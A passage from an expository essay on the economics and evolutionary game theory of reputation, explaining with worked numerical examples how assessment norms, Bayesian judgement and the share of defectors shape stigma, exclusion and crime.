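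3. If committed players defect only rarely, 100 lone defections by them lead to at least 60 by strategic players, then 36, and so on, for a total of at least 150.

At most 40 per cent of lone defectors are therefore committed players, and the rest are strategic players.

When both sides defected, however, at least one of them was probably a committed player. An observer therefore has more to fear from someone who defected on a defector than from someone who defected on a cooperator. The best response is to defect on anyone with a mutual defection on their record, but this destroys the incentive to punish. Anyone who defects on a suspected cheat risks a mutual defection, which is now the worst record to have.

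The problem arises whenever *g* is greater than (*l* + 1)/2, meaning that a lone defector gains more than half of what the victim loses. Heller and Mohlin call these games acute and all other games mild.

In another case, observers learn only that a past encounter ended in conflict, as when two traders blame each other and nobody can tell who cheated. A lone defection then damages the victim's record as well as the defector's. In the example, each damaged record has to lead to at least 0.6 further defections, so every defection leads to at least 1.2 more and defection spreads.

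The table shows when cooperation is possible if players see at least two past encounters.

| Game | Example (*g*, *l*) | Partner's actions only | Whether there was a conflict | Both sides' actions | Partner's actions towards cooperators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, *g* below *l* | 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mild, *g* above *l* | 0.6, 0.4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acute, *g* below *l* | 2.4, 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
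| Acute, *g* above *l* | 2.3, 1.7 | No | No | No | Yes |

The approach in the last column works in every game because it hides how people treat defectors. Players can therefore punish a defector without it going on their record. A village could do something similar by never repeating gossip about how anyone treated a known thief.

This solution depends on the behaviour of committed players. If they defect most of the time, strategic players will usually recognise them and defect first. Most encounters in which only one side defected will then be between strategic players, so a lone defection no longer suggests that someone is dangerous. Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation fails in this case, whether players see both sides' actions or only actions towards cooperators. The simpler rule based on the partner's actions alone is safer for a population with many outright committed defectors,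 because it works however the committed players behave, provided that *g* is below *l*.

### Norms for judging a defection

Another approach, as in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, gives each person a good or bad reputation and updates it by a rule called an assessment norm. The usual setting is a donation game, in which a donor decides whether to give up some of their own payoff to help a recipient while an observer watches. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) compare five common norms in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*. The table shows the donor's new reputation under each norm.

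| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Staying | Good | Bad | No change | No change |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Scoring, Simple Standing and Stern Judging have the same rules for how to treat people with good reputations, but different rules for judging someone who refuses to help a thief. Under Scoring, only the act counts, so anyone who punishes a thief by refusing help loses their own good reputation. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the refusal is a justified defection, and the person who refused keeps their good reputation.

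Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched 4,096 combinations of a rule for acting and a norm for judging. They found eight, now known as the "leading eight", that keep cooperation both high and stable. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) explain in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* that all eight let a good person refuse to help a bad one without losing their good reputation. They add that the evidence is mixed on whether real people regard such refusals as justified.

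Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, extended the search to 1,048,576 combinations and to several kinds of game. A group of 1,024 stood out as both stable and highly cooperative. In all of them, people in good standing cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Observers judge a person good if and only if that person followed the rule for acting, at least when the partner also followed it.

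Peña and colleagues describe such a norm as a way to sort people. A reputation is most useful when it separates those who follow the rule from everyone else. If the norm also gives good reputations to people who break the rule, a good reputation is weaker evidence that someone follows it.

The least intuitive consequence is that observers must think worse of someone for helping a bad person. Someone who helps everybody differs from a rule-follower mainly in helping the few people with bad reputations. If observers approve of this help, they can't tell the two apart, and people who help everybody can spread. Observers approve of it under four of the leading eight strategies, and these four fail in stag hunts, games where each player does best by matching the other's action. Only two of the leading eight, one of which uses Stern Judging, belong to the group of 1,024.

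All these results assume that everyone agrees about who is good. The 2023 paper *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* gives a simple example of what can go wrong when people form their own opinions. One person refuses to help another because he thinks badly of her. She and a third person both think she is good, so they now think badly of him.

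Each disagreement about someone's reputation can cause more, because people who think badly of him will refuse to help him and may then lose their own good reputations with people who think well of him. The problem is worst under Stern Judging. According to Morsky and colleagues, private opinions of each person under that norm settle at half good and half bad, whatever that person does. Reputations then carry no information, and people who never help take over the population.

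### When every observer applies Bayes' rule

Observers in most of these models judge people by what they see, without allowing for mistakes. Morsky and colleagues model observers who do allow for them. Their population contains people who always help, people who never help, and "discriminators", who help only those they think are good. The more successful types become more common over time.

A donor who means to help makes an execution error with probability *e*₁, and an observer makes an observation error with probability *e*₂. The probability that an observer correctly sees an intended act of help as help is

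ε = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₁*e*₂

The second part covers cases where the two errors cancel out. If a fraction *g* of the population is good (this *g* has nothing to do with Heller and Mohlin's), the probability that a donor is good after an observer sees a defection on a good person is

(1 − ε)*g* / [(1 − ε)*g* + (1 − *e*₂)(1 − *g*)]

With both error rates at 1 per cent, ε is 0.9802. If 90 per cent of people are good, the numerator is 0.0198 × 0.90, or 0.0178. The denominator adds 0.99 × 0.10, or 0.099, to this, so the probability that the donor is good is about 0.15. If 99 per cent are good, the same calculation gives 0.66. The observer saw the same act in both cases, but in the second population it was probably a mistake.

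This resembles the posterior for committed defection, except that a good person here is someone who currently has a good reputation. The prior therefore depends on earlier judgements as well as on what kinds of people there are, so harsh judgements lower the prior that observers use later.

Each observer then calls the donor good with the calculated probability. At 0.66, about two observations in three lead to forgiveness.

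#### Why this usually lowers cooperation

Morsky and colleagues ran their model from many starting mixes of the three types and averaged the results, with help worth three times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up. Reasoning by Bayes' rule led to less cooperation than taking observations at face value under every norm except Scoring. The drop in cooperation was smallest when errors were rare. When people formed private opinions, the drop was small under Simple Standing and Staying, and at high error rates Simple Standing produced about as much cooperation with Bayesian reasoning as without it.

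The main reason is that forgiveness also protects people who never help. As a rough calculation, suppose nearly everyone is a discriminator with a good reputation. Someone who never helps saves 1 unit of payoff in each turn as donor, and loses 3 whenever a bad reputation makes someone refuse to help them. Never helping is therefore the better strategy if fewer than a third of refusals lead to a bad reputation. When 99 per cent of people have good reputations, observers forgive about two thirds of refusals, so never helping roughly breaks even. If the share of people with good reputations rose, observers would forgive more and people who never help would become more common.

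Under Simple Standing, Staying and Stern Judging with shared reputations, the cooperative equilibrium contains a few people who never help. Without Bayesian reasoning, it would instead contain some who always help. The observers' beliefs are accurate in both cases, but accurate beliefs don't necessarily make defection unprofitable, which cooperation depends on.

Shunning fails in a different way, because anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever they do. The share of people with good reputations falls, and so does observers' prior that a given person is good. More people then meet someone bad, and the share keeps falling until nobody has a good reputation. Observers who don't reason about errors sometimes mistake a bad recipient for a good one, which preserves enough good reputations for cooperation to survive in some conditions.

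#### Why Scoring is different

The usual problem with Scoring is that it is too harsh. Observers lower a person's reputation for every defection, including accidents and refusals to help thieves. This gradually ruins the reputations of people who cooperate, and eventually everyone defects.

Bayes' rule offsets this. When most people are good, observers attribute many defections to error, so cooperative people keep their reputations. All three types can then survive together, but only if errors are rare enough and the population starts with enough discriminators. Otherwise cooperation still collapses.

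Bayesian forgiveness helps when a norm condemns too many people, as Scoring does. Simple Standing already excuses justified defections, so extra forgiveness under that norm mostly benefits people who never help.

In Morsky and colleagues' model, observers begin each judgement from the share of good people in the population and ignore what they already knew about the donor. The Bayesian Reciprocator, by contrast, remembers a partner's earlier gifts. Morsky and colleagues' results are therefore a reason for caution about judging strangers from a single act, but they apply less to people who keep track of individuals. Morsky and colleagues also assume that everyone knows the true error rates and that reasoning takes no effort.

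### Optimism and pessimism across a population

Observers may misjudge how many people are good. Morsky and colleagues model optimism by moving the believed share part of the way towards 100 per cent, and pessimism by moving it part of the way towards zero. The table shows how a bias of 25 per cent changes the probability that someone seen defecting against a good person is good, again with 1 per cent error rates.

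| True share of good people | Correct belief | Optimistic belief | Pessimistic belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

Pessimism has a much larger effect than optimism when nearly everyone is good. It lowers the believed share of good people from 99 to 74 per cent, which makes almost every apparent defection look deliberate. Optimism can raise that share only slightly above 99 per cent.

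In the model, optimism usually reduces cooperation because discriminators think too well of people who never help, and so keep helping them. With private opinions under Simple Standing, the drop in cooperation stays fairly small until the optimism is extreme, when discriminators die out and everyone defects.

The effects of pessimism depend on whether people share reputations. If they do, a little pessimism can help discriminators under Simple Standing, who then waste less help on people who never return it. Strong pessimism destroys cooperation.

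If opinions are private, even slight pessimism hurts discriminators. They refuse to help people whom others consider good, and those others then refuse to help them. People who always help avoid this problem and become more common. Because one cooperative type is replacing another, total cooperation changes little until pessimism is so strong that discriminators trust nobody.

The effects again differ under scoring, where optimism lets cooperation survive from a wider range of starting populations, but a larger share of the resulting population never helps. Pessimism has the opposite effects.

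Mild pessimism may be the most realistic case, since *Homo cooperans* found that people in nearly every country surveyed underestimated how cooperative others were. If people also judge strangers privately, by a rule like Simple Standing, the model predicts about as much cooperation as it would with accurate beliefs. But fewer people would withhold help, and a larger share of those who did would lose their good reputations for it.

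## How severity changes with the share of defectors when behaviour stays the same

In Morsky and colleagues' model, observers were less forgiving when they thought fewer people were good. It seems natural to conclude that a village with more committed defectors should treat each thief more harshly. But harsher treatment could mean thinking worse of the thief, treating the thief much worse than other people, or finding a new partner. A larger share of defectors always does the first, but it can have the opposite effect on the other two. (A fine meant to deter theft is a separate matter, because its minimum size doesn't depend on the share of defectors.)

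To isolate the effect of the share of committed defectors (π), suppose that they steal in 80 per cent of months (d = 0.8) and conditional cooperators in 10 per cent (c = 0.1), whatever the value of π. This assumption can't hold for long, since conditional cooperators would eventually steal more often if the canal were full of thieves. The canal results below are original calculations from Bayes' rule, not findings from a published model of sanctions.

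### The posterior always rises

Writing v for the violation rate, πd + (1 − π)c, a small increase in π raises the posterior for a thief by

dc / v²

times as much. This is positive whenever both kinds of farmer sometimes steal, so more defectors always make a thief look worse. Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence Threshold and the Geometry of Screening Curves*, derives the same expression for medical tests. There, π is the share of people who have the disease, d is the chance that the test detects it in a sick person, and c is the chance that it wrongly flags a healthy one.

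Adding one percentage point of defectors has the largest effect when defectors are rare. When there are almost none, it adds nearly eight points to the posterior probability that a thief is a committed defector. It adds 1.4 points at π = 0.20 and only 0.15 at π = 0.90, where a thief is already almost certain to be a committed defector.

Balayla describes a "screening paradox" that follows from this. If a test leads to treatment that makes the disease rarer, a positive result becomes less reliable. Similarly, if a village expelled committed defectors until their share fell from 0.20 to 0.05, the probability that the next thief is one would fall from 0.67 to 0.30. The villagers would then have to become more forgiving to keep their judgements accurate.

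### Stigma can rise, fall or do both

Stigma also depends on what people think of those who obey the rule, because it is a comparison. Suppose for now that neighbours notice every theft. The probability that a farmer who stole nothing this month is a committed defector is then π(1 − d)/(1 − v), which also rises with π. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, an introductory article, makes the equivalent point about tests, that when a disease is more common, a positive result is more reliable and a negative result is less reliable.

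Subtracting one probability from the other gives

stigma = π(1 − π)(d − c) / (v(1 − v))

| Share of defectors (π) | Violation rate | Posterior for a thief | Posterior for someone seen to comply | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

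(The last column uses unrounded probabilities, so it can differ by 0.01 from the columns beside it.)

Stigma is the same when the share of defectors, π, is 0.70 as when it is 0.20, and it is only slightly higher at 0.90 than at 0.05. At π = 0.20, another percentage point of defectors raises the posterior probability of being a defector by 1.4 points for a thief and 0.3 points for someone who complied, so the gap widens. At π = 0.70, neighbours are already nearly certain that a thief is a defector, so another percentage point raises the thief's posterior by only 0.2 points. It raises the posterior for someone who complied by 1.1 points, so the gap narrows.

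The gap is widest when the two probabilities rise at the same rate, which happens when

π / (1 − π) = √(c(1 − c) / (d(1 − d)))

On the canal, the right side is √(0.09/0.16), or 0.75, which corresponds to a π of 0.43.

Stigma follows a different path if one kind of farmer is perfectly consistent. The table compares the canal with two such cases.

| | π = 0.05 | π = 0.20 | π = 0.43 | π = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
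| Committed defectors always steal (d = 1, c = 0.1) | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Conditional cooperators never steal (d = 0.8, c = 0) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Both sometimes steal and sometimes don't (d = 0.8, c = 0.1) | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

If committed defectors steal every month, anyone who complies must be a conditional cooperator, however rare conditional cooperators are. Raising the share of committed defectors, π, then worsens only the opinion of thieves, so stigma rises at every level of π. If conditional cooperators never steal, a thief must be a committed defector, however rare committed defectors are. In that case, a higher π only makes people who did not steal this month more likely to be committed defectors, so stigma falls at every level of π. Rasmusen (1995), in *Stigma and Self-Fulfilling Expectations of Criminality*, models the stigma of a criminal conviction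 in this second case.

Medical researchers use the same gap to compare tests. Trillenberg and Schepers‐von Ohlen (2025), in *Utility of the Predictive Summary Index for Comparison of Diagnostic Protocols*, calculated it for tests for myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease. The better test detected 71 per cent of patients with the disease and wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of the others. The gap was 0.82 in their sample, where 29 per cent of people had the disease. They found that the gap rises and then falls as the disease becomes more common, and that it peaks at a lower disease rate when a test is better at clearing healthy people than at detecting sick ones. By the formula above, the gap for their test peaks when 25 per cent of people have the disease. This confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that neighbours judge one another this way.

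#### When neighbours miss some thefts

Neighbours usually learn of only some thefts, so a farmer with a clean record may not have been caught. Fluet and Mungan (2020), in *Reputational versus Beckerian Sanctions*, include this possibility in a model of crime. They define the reputational sanction as the difference between the average quality of people with a clean record and that of convicts. When the authorities seldom catch offenders, a clean record is weaker evidence that someone has not offended, so the difference shrinks.

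On the canal, if neighbours learn of a share m of all thefts, then

stigma = (posterior for a thief − π) / (1 − mv)

When the share of defectors, π, is 0.20, stigma falls from 0.61 when people learn of every theft to 0.53 when they learn of half, and to 0.47 when they learn of almost none. At π = 0.90, it falls from 0.32 to 0.14 and then 0.09. Poor detection weakens stigma most where defectors are common, because stigma there depends mostly on a clean record being evidence that someone is not a defector.

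The rising case in the table is also fragile. If committed defectors steal every month but neighbours miss a few thefts, some committed defectors have clean records, and stigma must then start to fall once π is high enough.

*Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) splits the gap for a medical test into the parts contributed by a positive result and by a negative one. On the canal, these parts are how much a theft raises the probability of committed defection above π and how much compliance lowers it below π. When π is 0.05, the theft accounts for 0.25 of the total stigma of 0.28. When π is 0.90, it accounts for only 0.09 of 0.32, and the rest is credit for people who complied.

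#### A model with the opposite shape

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, find that reputational pressure to do the right thing usually follows a U shape. It is weakest when about half the population complies, and stronger when nearly everyone or hardly anyone does. When nearly everyone complies, failing to do so reveals a lot about a person because only the worst people fail, and when hardly anyone does, as with donating a kidney to a stranger, complying brings great honour because only the best people do it.

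The results differ because Bénabou and Tirole keep the population the same and vary how many people choose to comply, for example by making compliance easier or harder. In the canal example, the mix of farmers changes while each kind behaves as before. Bénabou and Tirole also assume that most people are neither very selfish nor very public-spirited. If many people are at each extreme instead, their model produces a hump too. The canal, with its two kinds of farmer, is closer to that case.

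### When replacing a thief pays

A farmer who replaces a thief with a random newcomer doesn't gain the full difference between a thief and someone who complied, because the newcomer may be a committed defector too. In the earlier example, replacing a partner pays only when the partner's posterior exceeds π by more than *k*/(*b* + *h*), or 0.20. Substituting the formula for the posterior gives

π(1 − π)(d − c) / v > 0.20

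This holds only when π is between about 0.04 and 0.76.

Just below the range, at π = 0.03, a thief has a 0.20 probability of being a committed defector. That is more than six times the probability for a stranger, but four out of five thieves are still conditional cooperators. On average, a newcomer would be worth 1.7 more to the farmer than the thief, which is less than the switching cost of 2.

Just above the range, at π = 0.80, the posterior probability that a thief is a committed defector is 0.97, but a newcomer has a 0.80 probability of being one too. The average gain from switching is again 1.7, so the farmer keeps the thief in this village as well. Here the reason is that a replacement would probably also be a committed defector, whereas in the other village it is that the thief is probably decent.

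The difference between the posterior and π is greatest at √c/(√d + √c), which is 0.26 on the canal. Balayla calls this point the prevalence threshold and says the posterior curve bends most sharply there. Replacing a thief with a stranger also gains the most at this point, nearly 4.8 before the cost of switching.

The table shows how the range depends on that cost and on whether there is a drought, which raises c to 0.4.

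| Cost of switching (*k*) | Normal month | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 to 0.88 | 0.13 to 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.04 to 0.76 | Never |
| 4 | 0.12 to 0.48 | Never |
| 5 | Never | Never |

A weak piece of evidence may therefore fail to justify replacing anyone, whatever the share of defectors. With *t* standing for *k*/(*b* + *h*), some value of π justifies replacement only if

d/c > ((1 + *t*) / (1 − *t*))²

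When *t* is 0.20, the likelihood ratio has to be above 2.25. It is 8 in a normal month, but only 2 in a drought.

#### Choosing the replacement more carefully

A farmer might do better to look for someone with a clean record, but that takes longer when more people have stolen. In Harel and Klement's model in *The economics of stigma*, law-abiding partners become harder to find as the authorities detect more offenders, so catching more people may weaken the deterrent effect of stigma.

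Suppose the farmer pays the switching cost of 2 for each candidate, finds out whether that person stole last month, and keeps looking until one did not. The search takes 1.3 candidates on average at π = 0.20 and 2.7 at π = 0.76. In the second village, the eventual partner has a 0.41 probability of being a committed defector, compared with 0.76 for a random newcomer. The range of π in which the farmer gains by dropping the thief is still exactly 0.04 to 0.76. At either end of that range, exchanging a thief for another candidate gains the farmer nothing, so rejecting thieves found during the search gains nothing either, though it helps between the two ends.

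#### If the farmer can manage alone

The upper limit disappears if the farmer can guard alone. After subtracting the loss from switching, a random newcomer is worth 4 − 10π, which is negative when π is above 0.40. If guarding alone is worth 0, the farmer should then drop the thief and guard alone.

Such a farmer drops a thief whenever π is above 0.04, but looks for a new partner only if π is below 0.40. Once π passes 0.87, he should leave even a partner who complied last month, if he has no other evidence about that partner. Exclusion in such a village is widespread but depends little on how people behaved.

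When defectors are common, whether people exclude thieves depends on how much they need partners. Farmers who cannot protect their crops alone will put up with known thieves, while those who can will withdraw from nearly everyone.

### Two reasons why violations become common

Villagers can see open gates and flooded fields more easily than they can tell how many of their neighbours are committed defectors. The drought in the running example doubles the violation rate from 24 to 48 per cent, but an increase in the share of defectors from 0.20 to 0.54 would have the same effect.

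| | Before | More thefts by conditional cooperators | More committed defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of defectors (π) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Probability that a conditional cooperator steals (c) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Violation rate | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Posterior for a thief | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Stigma | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Posterior minus π | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Does replacing a thief pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

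The same rise in thefts can thus halve the posterior or raise it almost to 1, so we can't predict whether sanctions will be harsher or milder just from knowing that violations are more common. Knowing that there are more committed defectors isn't enough either. In the last column, neighbours think worse of a thief than before and the stigma is slightly greater, but replacing the thief gains less because newcomers are also more likely to be committed defectors. If π rose further to 0.80, the posterior would reach 0.97, but stigma would fall to 0.50 and replacement would no longer be worthwhile.

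*Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) models how questioning established practice, for example by asking a colleague to justify a proposal, becomes less suspicious as more well-meaning people do it. Some people ask out of diligence and others to obstruct or attract attention, and observers can't tell which. The amount of hostile questioning is fixed because those who do it have no standing to lose. In this respect they resemble committed defectors.

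If there are 10 hostile questions and 5 diligent ones, the probability that a given question is hostile is 0.67. With 20 diligent questions, it is 0.33. If the losses and gains are the same as in the canal case, Galindo-Silva's observers would tolerate a question up to a probability of 0.60, the same cut-off as for a farmer who has no newcomer to turn to. Above that cut-off, more people break off contact as the probability rises, because some find it easier to do so than others. Increasing the diligent questions from 5 to 20 would therefore end the exclusion, even though the number of hostile questions is unchanged.

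Changing what counts as a violation can have a similar effect. Mungan (2016), in *Stigma Dilution and Over-Criminalization*, argues that criminalising acts that reveal little about character weakens the stigma of a criminal record, which reduces the deterrence of serious crimes. Suppose the village keeps a register of thieves, then also starts listing anyone who lets goats graze on the canal bank. Half the farmers of each kind do this in any month, whether or not they steal. The register now lists 90 per cent of committed defectors and 55 per cent of conditional cooperators. With π at 0.20, the probability that someone on the register is a committed defector falls from 0.67 to 0.29.

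Thieves benefit from this without stealing any less, because the register no longer distinguishes them from people with goats. The estimate for someone with no entry is still 0.05, so stigma falls only because people think better of those on the list. Recording which offence each person committed would restore the original 0.67 for thieves. In a blog post about the theory, *how criminalizing minor offenses can mean there is less of a deterrent* (2016), Mungan says that American criminal records are often too cryptic for this, and suggests treating minor offences as civil infractions or letting people expunge them. Mungan cites a London policing experiment with cannabis as consistent with the theory, but acknowledges that the size of the effect is unknown.

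Both causes can also operate at once, and their effects on the posterior can cancel out. If c doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 and π rises from 0.20 to one third, the violation rate rises from 24 to 40 per cent, but the probability that a thief is a committed defector stays at 0.67.

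## How severity changes when people respond to the sanction

Holding everyone's behaviour fixed isolates the effect of a larger share of defectors, but strategic players respond to the sanction. If being known as a thief does them little harm, more of them will steal, which may reduce that harm further. We therefore have to work out the sanction and the number of violations together.

### Why a common crime carries a smaller penalty

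In Rasmusen's model of crime, the sanction is a lower wage. Employers can see who has a conviction, but not who has committed a crime. Workers who commit crimes produce *y* less than honest ones, perhaps because they steal from the firm. A share θ of workers commit crimes. The courts convict a share α of these workers and never convict anyone innocent.

Everyone with a conviction is a criminal, so employers pay them the lower wage. Workers without one are a mixture of honest people and criminals whom the courts missed. Employers can't tell them apart and pay them all the average of what they produce. The difference between the two wages is

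wage penalty = y(1 − θ) / (1 − αθ)

The table assumes that the courts convict half of all criminals and that *y* is 10.

| Share of workers who commit crimes (θ) | Honest share of those without a conviction | Wage penalty for a conviction | Expected loss from committing a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 67% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 18% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

A convicted worker earns the same wage in every row. The penalty shrinks because a clean record is worth less when so many people with clean records are criminals.

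Suppose a tenth of workers would commit crimes whatever the penalty and a tenth never would. The other 80 per cent would each gain 3 from crime, after subtracting official punishment and their own scruples but before any wage loss. If 10 per cent of workers are criminals, the expected wage loss is 4.7, which is more than 3, so the 80 per cent stay honest and the share of criminals stays at 10 per cent. If 90 per cent are criminals, the expected loss is only 0.9, so the 80 per cent commit crimes and the share stays at 90 per cent. The share can therefore settle at either level with the same people and the same laws.

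The expected loss is exactly 3 when 57 per cent of workers are criminals, which is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. With slightly fewer criminals, crime isn't worthwhile and the share falls to 10 per cent. With slightly more, it rises to 90 per cent. Rasmusen proves that whenever there are three equilibria, the outer two are stable and the middle one is a tipping point.

Everyone, including habitual criminals, is better off when crime is rare. Half of habitual criminals escape conviction, and when crime is rare, those who escape earn 9.5 more than a convict instead of 1.8 more.

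A temporary change in the law can have lasting effects in this model. Suppose shorter sentences raise the gain from crime from 3 to 5. The gain now exceeds the expected wage loss of 4.7, so the 80 per cent turn to crime. Restoring the old sentences brings the gain back to 3, but the expected wage loss has fallen to 0.9, so they keep committing crimes. The government would have to push the gain below 0.9 and keep it low until the share of criminals fell below 57 per cent. Rasmusen calls this a "big push" and says that if it is too expensive, the best policy in a high-crime society may be more lenient than in a low-crime one.

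Catching more people also deters crime more than punishing them harder. Convicting half of all criminals and fining them 4 gives the same average fine, 2, as convicting a tenth and fining them 20. But when 10 per cent of workers are criminals, the expected wage loss is 4.7 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. A higher conviction rate makes a criminal more likely to have a record and makes a clean record stronger evidence that a worker is not a criminal.

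Rasmusen suggests that the United States moved from the low-crime equilibrium to the high-crime one. Reported crime rose by 294 per cent between 1960 and 1980, while the number of new prisoners per crime fell by 58 per cent. During the 1980s, the number of prisoners per crime rose by 118 per cent, yet crime rose by 8 per cent. The model could explain this pattern, but so could any lasting change that made crime more attractive, and none of these figures measures stigma. Estimates of the wage penalty also differ. Rasmusen cites one study in which convicted bank embezzlers lost 39 per cent of their income in the short run, and others in which the loss was brief or wages rose.

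The model also applies only if crime is very common. If the share of criminals rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the wage penalty falls by only about 2 per cent. Rasmusen answers that crime is common enough in some groups. In 1993, 11 per cent of American men aged 18 to 34 were in jail or prison, on probation or on parole.

### If crime only reveals who the bad workers are

So far, crime itself has made workers less productive, which economists call moral hazard. In Rasmusen's second version, adverse selection, crime does no such damage. Some workers are less productive from the start and always commit crimes, so they are committed defectors. The rest are more productive and commit crimes only if it pays, like strategic players. Writing π for the share of committed defectors, and subtracting one of Rasmusen's wage formulas from the other, gives

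wage penalty = (π / θ) × y(1 − θ) / (1 − αθ)

The new factor, π/θ, is the posterior probability that a convict is a committed defector, and it falls as strategic players turn to crime. With π at 0.10 and the other numbers unchanged, the two versions compare as follows.

| Share of workers who commit crimes (θ) | Penalty if crime damages workers | Penalty if crime only reveals them |
|---|---|---|
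| 10% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Stigma is much more fragile in the second version. If strategic players again gain 3 from crime, the tipping point is about 15 per cent instead of 57 per cent. This is because each strategic player who turns to crime improves the average quality of convicts, whereas in the first version a new criminal becomes as bad an employee as the others.

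In the high-crime equilibrium of the second version, everyone commits crimes and a conviction carries no penalty. Less productive workers prefer this equilibrium because employers can no longer identify them, while more productive workers prefer the low-crime equilibrium. Researchers could in principle use wage records to test which version is closer to the truth, because as crime spreads, convicts' wages stay the same in the first version and rise in the second.

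When no strategic player commits crimes, θ equals π, and a larger share of committed defectors makes the sanction milder, as it did on the canal when conditional cooperators never stole. Once π passes 57 per cent, the penalty can't deter strategic players, even if they have all been honest until then. Ghosh and Ray found the reverse for exclusion. In their model, exclusion hurts only if enough people are short-sighted to make new partners risky.

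### Sanctions that consist of losing cooperation

The same feedback can arise without wages. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) models people who play a prisoner's dilemma twice, first when young with an old partner and later when old with a young one. Anyone who defects on a cooperator when young carries a mark that the next partner can see. Some people are honest, meaning they cooperate with unmarked partners and defect on marked ones. The rest are strategic, so they always defect in their second and last game.

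Suppose 60 per cent of people are honest, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 3. A young strategic player who defects on an honest old partner gains 2 now but gives up a clean record. With that record, the player could defect in old age and get 3 whenever the young partner cooperated. If only honest young people cooperate, the record is worth 1.8 on average, which is less than the 2 gained by defecting now, so the player does better to defect. If every young person cooperates with unmarked partners, the record is worth 3 and the player does better to keep it.

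Everyone defects on marked people in both cases, but the sanction is more severe in the second because people with clean records are treated better.

Players also differ in how much they lose when they cooperate with someone who defects. With these differences included, the tipping point comes when 24 per cent of strategic young players cooperate with unmarked partners. If people expect more than that, cooperation spreads to everyone, and if they expect less, it disappears among strategic players. The cooperative equilibrium is easier to reach when more people are honest, since the tipping point is 45 per cent when 55 per cent of people are honest and 6 per cent when 65 per cent are.

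In both models, people expect others to go on behaving as they just have. In Galindo-Silva's model, they look ahead but reconsider their habits only occasionally. For a range of starting points, whether a group recovers can then depend on whether its members expect it to. Below that range, the group fails even if its members expect it to recover. Because only some members reconsider at any moment, a short campaign may fail however generous it is.

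### Honour, stigma and people who differ by degree

In Rasmusen's first model, a criminal is always *y* worse than an honest worker. Bénabou and Tirole instead let people vary continuously from very selfish to very public-spirited, so the difference between those who comply and those who don't depends on where the line between them falls. A person complies if

public spirit + reward for complying + social pressure ≥ cost of complying

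Social pressure is how much people care about their reputation multiplied by the difference between the average public spirit of people who comply and that of people who don't. The first average determines the honour of complying, and the second determines the stigma of not complying.

The next table is for a case where public spirit follows a bell curve and the weight on reputation is 1. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary.

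| Share who comply | Honour (compliers' distance above average) | Stigma (violators' distance below average) | Social pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 76% | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The last column has the U shape described earlier, and when almost everyone complies, nearly all of the pressure comes from stigma.

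This depends on the curve having a single peak. If people were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving the dividing line from 0.4 down to 0.2 would lower the average complier from 0.7 to 0.6 and the average violator from 0.2 to 0.1. The difference would stay at 0.5, and pressure would be the same at every level of compliance. On a bell curve, most people are near the middle, so moving a low line lower adds a few people to a large group of compliers and hardly changes their average. It also removes the mildest cases from a small group of violators, which lowers their average more, so stigma grows faster than honour shrinks.

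If people care enough about their reputations, this can produce more than one equilibrium. Suppose reputation has a weight of 2 and the burden of complying is 2.7. When 95 per cent comply, the person on the borderline has a public spirit of −1.64 and feels a pressure of 4.34, which add up to 2.7, so he is indifferent. If compliance falls slightly, the next person on the borderline has more public spirit, but the pressure drops by more than enough to offset it, and compliance keeps falling until it settles at 76 per cent. If compliance rises slightly, the pressure grows until everyone complies. When public spirit follows a bell curve, a reputation weight of 1 or less gives only one equilibrium. Bénabou and Tirole confine their paper to cases with a single equilibrium.

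Removing the most selfish people from a population makes stigma milder. Suppose 95 per cent comply and the most selfish 2 per cent leave. The remaining violators average 1.82 below the old population mean instead of 2.06, while the compliers are the same people as before. With a weight of 1, the pressure to comply falls from 2.17 to 1.93, and some people who were barely willing to comply will stop.

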